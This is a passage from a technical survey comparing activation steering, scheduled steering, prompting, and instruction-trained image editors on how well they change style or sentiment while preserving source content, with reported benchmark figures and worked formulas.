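A diffusion language model revises the whole text at every step, so we can choose which steps to steer, as in image editing. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) began by measuring when topic, sentiment and style appear in the activations of four such models. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for each property and tracked how these features grew.

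In MDLM, a small model (124 million parameters), topic features reached half their growth after 2% of the process, and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of sentiment growth came in the first eighth of the process, while topic and style developed more gradually. This fits the earlier finding that sentiment guidance on LLaDA can stop while half the text is still masked. In DREAM-7B, topic, sentiment and style all appeared only in the last quarter. So the rule that broad features come first doesn't give a schedule that works for every model.

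Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the process into blocks and set each block's steering strength in proportion to how much the property grows there. The block with the most growth gets the full strength.

A simplified calculation shows why steering only at certain places or moments can help. Suppose steering at step $t$ with strength $\alpha_t$ has benefit $\alpha_t s_t$ and does damage $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. The best strength is then proportional to $s_t/c_t$. Now suppose $c_t$ has the same value $c$ in each of eight blocks, but only one block responds to steering. A strength of 1 in that block does $0.5c$ of damage, while the same strength in all eight does $4c$ for the same benefit. If all the blocks respond equally, varying the strength between them doesn't reduce the damage. With equal $c_t$, a schedule based on the growth patterns that Zhou and colleagues measured would reduce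 the damage by a factor of 1.4 to 5.

They then steered each model toward one property at a time. The table shows how confident a classifier was that the text had the property, and how fluent a language model judged it on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Property: constant | Property: scheduled | Fluency: unsteered | Fluency: constant | Fluency: scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
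| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| DREAM | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

The schedule always improved fluency, but on SEDD and LLaDA it also weakened the property. When Zhou and colleagues compared settings with equally strong properties, the scheduled text was better 82% of the time. It also beat constant steering within a limited interval, an approach borrowed from image guidance, in 72% of such comparisons. But among settings with equal text quality, the schedule gave the stronger property only 47% of the time. If the schedule clearly offered a better trade-off, it should have won most of these comparisons too, so its advantage is less certain than it looks from the 82% figure.

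The most relevant result for retaining content is how much steering changed properties it wasn't meant to change, for example whether making a text positive also changed its topic. On MDLM, these changes reached 57 percentage points with constant steering and 33 with the schedule, which is still large.

Sun and colleagues tried constant steering on DREAM-7B, again to increase refusals, adding the vector at each of 16 denoising steps:

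| Method | Attacks refused | Average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 51.5% | 33.8% |
| Steering, strength 0.18 | 72.0% | 4.6% |
| Steering, strength 0.20 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Steering, strength 0.22 | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| Edited weights | 88.0% | 18.8% |

Steering increased refusals only at values between about 0.18 and 0.20, and even in that range the model lost nearly all its ability to answer other questions. Sun and colleagues explain that the effect builds up from step to step. Editing the weights worked better, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. These figures come from a single run.

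Constant steering doesn't always ruin DREAM. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, steering with a plain difference of averages gave a property score of 95.5% and a fluency score of 2.96, well above the 2.21 for their scheduled method. DREAM forms topic, sentiment and style late, so steering for refusals only in the last steps might avoid much of the damage, but neither group tried it.

### Why a gate isn't a mask

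With a pixel mask, the denoiser may alter the sand in the background at every step, but the software puts the original sand back each time. A closed gate adds no change of its own to an activation, but it doesn't undo the effects of earlier changes.

Steering can affect an unsteered token in two ways. It can change the words before the token, which changes what fits next, or it can leave those words alone but change their activations, which affect later tokens through attention. The second effect can be strong. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments with the fixed target, steering only the response tokens raised honesty on Llama from 24 to 42, and steering the prompt as well raised it to 77. The prompt's words were the same, so the extra 35 points came from changes to its activations.

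This is a problem for the refund reply because the model may get the amount from the customer's message. Steering the prompt's tokens changes the activations that "84" depends on, even if the gate is closed when the model writes "84". Steering only the response avoids this but was much less effective in these tests.

Fixing the tokens themselves is closer to using an image mask. If a masked diffusion language model keeps "refund 84 dollars" and "March 14" visible from start to finish, those tokens are guaranteed to stay unchanged, just as pixels protected by a mask are. But the model could still change their meaning by writing "not" before "refund".

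## Is it better to show the model the clean original?

Since 2022, developers have trained image editors that receive an instruction and the unaltered picture, rather than a copy partly obscured by noise. Many leading editors now work this way. For the same amount of change, they keep more of the original than editors that rely on the noisy copy, but they still make changes nobody asked for, and the errors add up over repeated edits. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an ordinary prompt that contains the text to rewrite.

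### Learning from pictures before and after

According to Huang and colleagues, *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) describes the first editor that learned to follow written instructions. Training it required pairs of pictures that differed only in the requested change, and hardly any existed. So the researchers wrote 700 examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and a new caption. They trained the language model GPT-3 on these and had it produce 454,445 more.

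Stable Diffusion then turned each pair of captions into a pair of training pictures for the new model, using Prompt-to-Prompt, an older editing method, to keep the layouts alike. Prompt-to-Prompt copies attention from one picture to the other for some of the steps, and the right share of steps was hard to predict. The software therefore made 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, copying attention for a random 10 to 90% of the steps, and kept at most four that passed a set of CLIP tests.

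The trained editor starts from pure noise and receives the clean original at every step, so nothing of the original has to survive the noise. There is no noise level to choose. The user sets two guidance scales instead, $s_I$ for the original image $I$ and $s_T$ for the text instruction $T$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\epsilon(I,\varnothing) - \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[\epsilon(I,T) - \epsilon(I,\varnothing)]$$

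Here $\epsilon(I,T)$ is the network's noise estimate given both the image and the instruction, and $\varnothing$ marks a missing input. So that the network could make all three estimates, Brooks and colleagues left out only the image in 5% of the training examples, only the instruction in another 5%, and both in another 5%.

The formula comes from splitting a probability into parts. For an edited picture $z$,

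$$\log P(z \mid I,T) = \log P(z) + \log P(I \mid z) + \log P(T \mid I,z) + \text{constant}$$

The second term, scaled by $s_I$, measures how well the result fits the original. The third, scaled by $s_T$, measures how well the result fits the instruction, given the original. At $s_I = 1$, the estimate without any input cancels out, leaving ordinary guidance with the original in both predictions.

Brooks and colleagues got the best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, though they adjusted the scales for each picture. To compare InstructPix2Pix with SDEdit, they fixed $s_T$ at 7.5 and varied $s_I$ from 1.0 to 2.2, and varied SDEdit's strength from 0.3 to 0.9. With both methods, stronger edits preserved less of the original, but for the same amount of intended change, InstructPix2Pix stayed notably closer to it. The comparison somewhat favors InstructPix2Pix, because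 they had also used the plot's two CLIP measures to select its training pictures.

The training data also affected the trade-off. With a smaller dataset, the editor mostly made subtle or stylistic changes. Without the CLIP tests, it kept less of the original. The editor also couldn't change the viewpoint, and it had trouble with counting and with swapping two objects.

### How current editors use the original

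*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes Black Forest Labs' image editor, which handles pictures as sequences of tokens. It places the original's tokens after the noisy tokens of the new picture, with a position code that keeps the two apart. Attention can then carry a detail from anywhere in the original to anywhere in the result. InstructPix2Pix instead stacks the two pictures on top of each other, a design that did worse in an early test for Kontext.

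The developers trained the editor on millions of examples, each containing an original image, an instruction and the edited result. They collected 1,026 test edits from users. Human raters ranked versions of the editor first for local edits and for changing text in a picture, and second to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 for edits to the whole picture.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image, described in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), encodes the original twice. A vision-language model extracts what the picture shows, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and decompresses pictures, keeps the visual detail. Using both helps because, as *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) explains, features that capture meaning often lack fine pixel-level information. *BLIP3o-NEXT* lists Qwen-Image at 4.27 out of 5 on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Scores for individual kinds of edit ranged from 3.43 to 4.81.

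In *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning to the successor's training, with separate rewards for following the instruction and for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They adjusted the reward weights during training so that the model wouldn't improve on one at the expense of the others. This is much the same balance as $s_I$ and $s_T$, except that the developers set it in advance.

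Giving a model the clean original makes it possible to preserve the details, but the model also has to learn to preserve them. In the developers' printed comparisons, the models were asked to put a hat on a cat and keep its posture. Alibaba's previous editor changed the cat's fur, and Wan2.7 Pro changed its pose. The new model did neither, but its developers chose the examples. In the broader test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions best but came second to last on consistency.

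### Fifty requests to change nothing

The weakness is easiest to measure when the user asks for no edit. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX.2 [klein], a small editor from the same company as Kontext, the instruction "Keep the image unchanged" and fed each output back in as the next input. The picture differed from the original by 0.41 in LPIPS after ten turns and by 0.73 after fifty. As a rough comparison, a single SDEdit edit at a strength of 0.4 changed pictures by 0.32 on Stable Diffusion 3.

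Part of the drift comes from compressing and decompressing the picture at every turn. But when Libman and colleagues passed the compressed picture straight to the next turn, the difference after fifty turns was still 0.70, so the editor causes most of the drift. Batifol and colleagues report that faces drift more slowly with Kontext than with two competitors, but also show visible artifacts after six edits.

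Libman and colleagues' remedy works by distinguishing local edits, which make large changes in a few places, from drift, which makes small changes everywhere. After each turn, their software splits the change into coarse and fine components and cancels those below a threshold, which is about 3.3 to 3.7 times the estimated drift for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. When compressed pictures were passed between turns, this cut the difference after fifty turns from 0.70 to 0.03.

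The same rule works badly for style. It weakened all six whole-picture edits they tried and almost completely undid the one that changed the style. Making a reply warmer is more like that edit than like adding a collar to a dog, because it changes many words a little. A filter that cancels small, widespread changes would probably cancel the warmth too.

*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the editor on its own outputs. The student model makes ten edits in a row, each on the result of the last. A frozen teacher model always receives the clean original, with all the instructions so far combined into one request. Training nudges the student's results toward those the teacher would favor. If the teacher received the student's last picture, it might preserve the damage from earlier edits along with everything else.

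The retraining took only 4.4 hours on one GPU and used 96 starting pictures. In Libman and colleagues' test, it reduced the difference after fifty requests to change nothing from 0.70 to 0.56, a much smaller reduction than their own method achieved. But in chains of ten real edits with FLUX.2 [klein], the retrained editor completed more of the edits.

Like the teacher, anyone who edits text with a prompt can work from the original. After asking for a warmer reply and then a shorter one, the user can return to the first version and ask for both changes at once. If the second version got an amount wrong, that error won't carry over to the third.

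### Where noising and inversion remain in use

Researchers still develop the older methods, mainly because these methods need no training pairs. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) recovers a prompt and the noise behind a picture, then edits words in the prompt to replace a subject or change a style. It shows examples of its edits but doesn't score them.

Inversion hasn't clearly improved with newer image models. *DCEdit* (2025) lists PIE-Bench results for methods that run on flow-matching models. Of these, FireFlow preserved structure best, with a structural change of 0.0248 and a background error of 0.00644. Direct Inversion had scored 0.0117 and 0.00329 on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the two methods' edits matched the prompt about equally well.

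In *Describe, Don't Dictate* (2025), a trained editor stayed closer to the original than the competing methods on almost every measure, with an LPIPS of 0.139 (lower is closer). RF-Edit, which needs no training, matched the prompt slightly better. Inverting the picture, as RF-Edit does, may therefore suit a user who cares more about the change than about the original.

### Prompting against steering

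If a prompt says "Make this reply warmer" and then quotes the reply, the model can attend to "84 dollars" in the original as it generates each token of the new version. EdiText needed a specially trained model to use the clean original as an extra input, but an ordinary language model can already copy from its prompt.

AxBench is the largest comparison of prompting with steering, though it doesn't involve rewriting. Wu and colleagues had two Gemma-2 models answer ordinary instructions while bringing in one of 500 concepts. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that worked best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

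Prompting averaged 0.894 on the combined score, which runs from 0 to 2. Fine-tuning methods averaged 0.615 to 0.741. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector from examples, averaged 0.543, and steering with a plain difference of averages scored 0.239. Prompting also gained the most from a bigger model, rising from about 0.71 with two billion parameters to 1.07 with nine billion. Stronger steering always lowered the score for relevance to the instruction.

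Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders, which had averaged only 0.165. With more carefully chosen and labeled features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. But LoRA's average of 0.615 was below prompting's, so the correction doesn't bring sparse autoencoders level with prompting. Sprejer and colleagues' results with Auto Steer also favored prompting where accuracy mattered.

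These results don't measure how well a rewritten text keeps its facts, because AxBench has no source text. Showing the model the source also doesn't guarantee that it will keep to the facts. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues studied, strongly steered models invented happy events even with the article in the prompt.

### Steering that depends on the current activation

A fixed vector makes the same change whatever the activation is. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace it with a trained network, $v_\theta$, that calculates a direction from the current activation and a short description of the concept, $c$. Their method, flow-based activation steering or FLAS, moves the activation in $N$ small steps:

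$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k,\ \tfrac{kT}{N},\ c\right)$$

$T$ sets the strength, and $N$ is normally 3. If $v_\theta$ always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with $\alpha = T$.

Suppose an activation is a single number and the network has learned the direction $5 - h$. With $T = 1$ and three steps, an activation of 2 moves to 3, 3.67 and then 4.11. An activation of 6, already past 5, moves back to 5.30. Adding a fixed vector of 2 to the original activations would instead give 4 and 8.

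The learned network also uses earlier tokens, so the change it makes differs from token to token. Its changes at different positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 1 for a fixed vector.

Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 AxBench concepts and tested it on familiar ones with new instructions, and on concepts left out of training. They used $T = 2$ throughout, without tuning it for each concept:

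| Method | Gemma-2-2B, familiar concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, familiar concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer uses a network to produce one vector from a description of the concept. The dashes mark a method that can't handle new concepts without examples. FLAS beats the fixed vector by a very wide margin and clearly beats prompting on the small model. On the larger model, its lead over prompting for new concepts is only 0.022. The small model's score is uncertain by about ±0.046, so a lead this small could easily be chance.

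Using several steps matters less than the name suggests. With one step ($N = 1$), FLAS still scored 0.837 on new concepts with the small model, above prompting. Two steps gave 0.970 and ten gave 1.020. Most of the improvement over a fixed vector therefore seems to come from training one network on thousands of concepts and letting it respond to the text. When trained on about 1,900 concepts, FLAS scored below prompting, and it overtook prompting somewhere before 5,500.

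GPT-4o-mini wrote the AxBench training responses and also judged the results, which may favor a method trained to imitate its writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA learned from the same kind of responses and scored below prompting. There is also still a trade-off between concept score and fluency. On the small model, raising $T$ to 4 increased the concept score to 1.33 but left fluency at only about 0.85 out of 2.

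FLAS avoids two limits of the activation model that Luo and colleagues trained, because it starts from the clean activation and can use other tokens. But after the first step, the network receives only the activation it has already moved, not the original. In the example above, two activations that were 4 apart end up 1.2 apart, whereas a fixed vector would keep them 4 apart. If that distance separates an 84-dollar reply from a 48-dollar one, adaptive steering could lose the amount more easily. Jin and colleagues didn't test for correct answers. A natural extension would be to give the network the original activation at every step, as InstructPix2Pix does with the picture.

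### A separate weight for the source text

The two-scale formula also suggests a way to weight the source text and the behavior separately in a language model. Let $S$ be the source text, $B$ the instruction about behavior and $z$ the next token. As a proposal, the text version would be

$$\log \tilde P(z) = \log P(z) + w_S\,[\log P(z \mid S) - \log P(z)] + w_B\,[\log P(z \mid S,B) - \log P(z \mid S)]$$

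followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. All three predictions include the reply written so far. The prediction with $S$ alone would use a neutral request such as "Rewrite this text". At $w_S = 1$, the formula reduces to single-scale guidance, in which only the behavior instruction differs between the two predictions.

Suppose that "84" competes only with "48". Its probability is 50% without the source, 96% with the source, and 90% when the warm instruction is added and slightly weakens the source's effect. Elsewhere in the text, "gladly" competes only with "refund", and its probabilities in the same three conditions are 50%, 33% and 67%.

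| $w_S$ | $w_B$ | Probability of "84" | Probability of "gladly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 56% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 86% | 96% |
| 2 | 3 | 97% | 94% |

A higher source weight restores the amount and reduces warmth only slightly, because the source is strong evidence about the amount and weak evidence about the adverb. This may work less well on real texts. A very curt source would also make the new reply more curt, since $w_S$ amplifies everything in the source, including its tone. A rare word from the source could appear in the wrong place, as "joyously" did, so the formula would need the same plausibility threshold. The formula also requires three predictions per token. A fair test would vary both weights and check the amounts, dates and negations directly.

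### What it costs

Training an image editor requires someone to create the data. Batifol and colleagues point out that editors trained on synthetic pairs inherit the faults of the software that produced the pairs. By the later stages of training Qwen-Image-2.0, editing examples made up 30% of the data.

Text examples are far cheaper to generate. Each AxBench training example cost less than $0.00006, so a million would cost under $60. But these examples show a concept in newly written answers rather than in rewrites of existing text. Training a model to rewrite without losing facts would require pairs of texts that contain the same facts, and checking that they do is more work than generating them.

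An instruction can also fail. When a user told Kontext to move a cup of coffee to the left, it added milk foam and didn't move the cup. With a language model, an instruction at the start of a long conversation might have less effect as the conversation grows, while a steering vector acts on each new token at the same strength. AxBench doesn't test this, because it scores single replies of at most 128 tokens.
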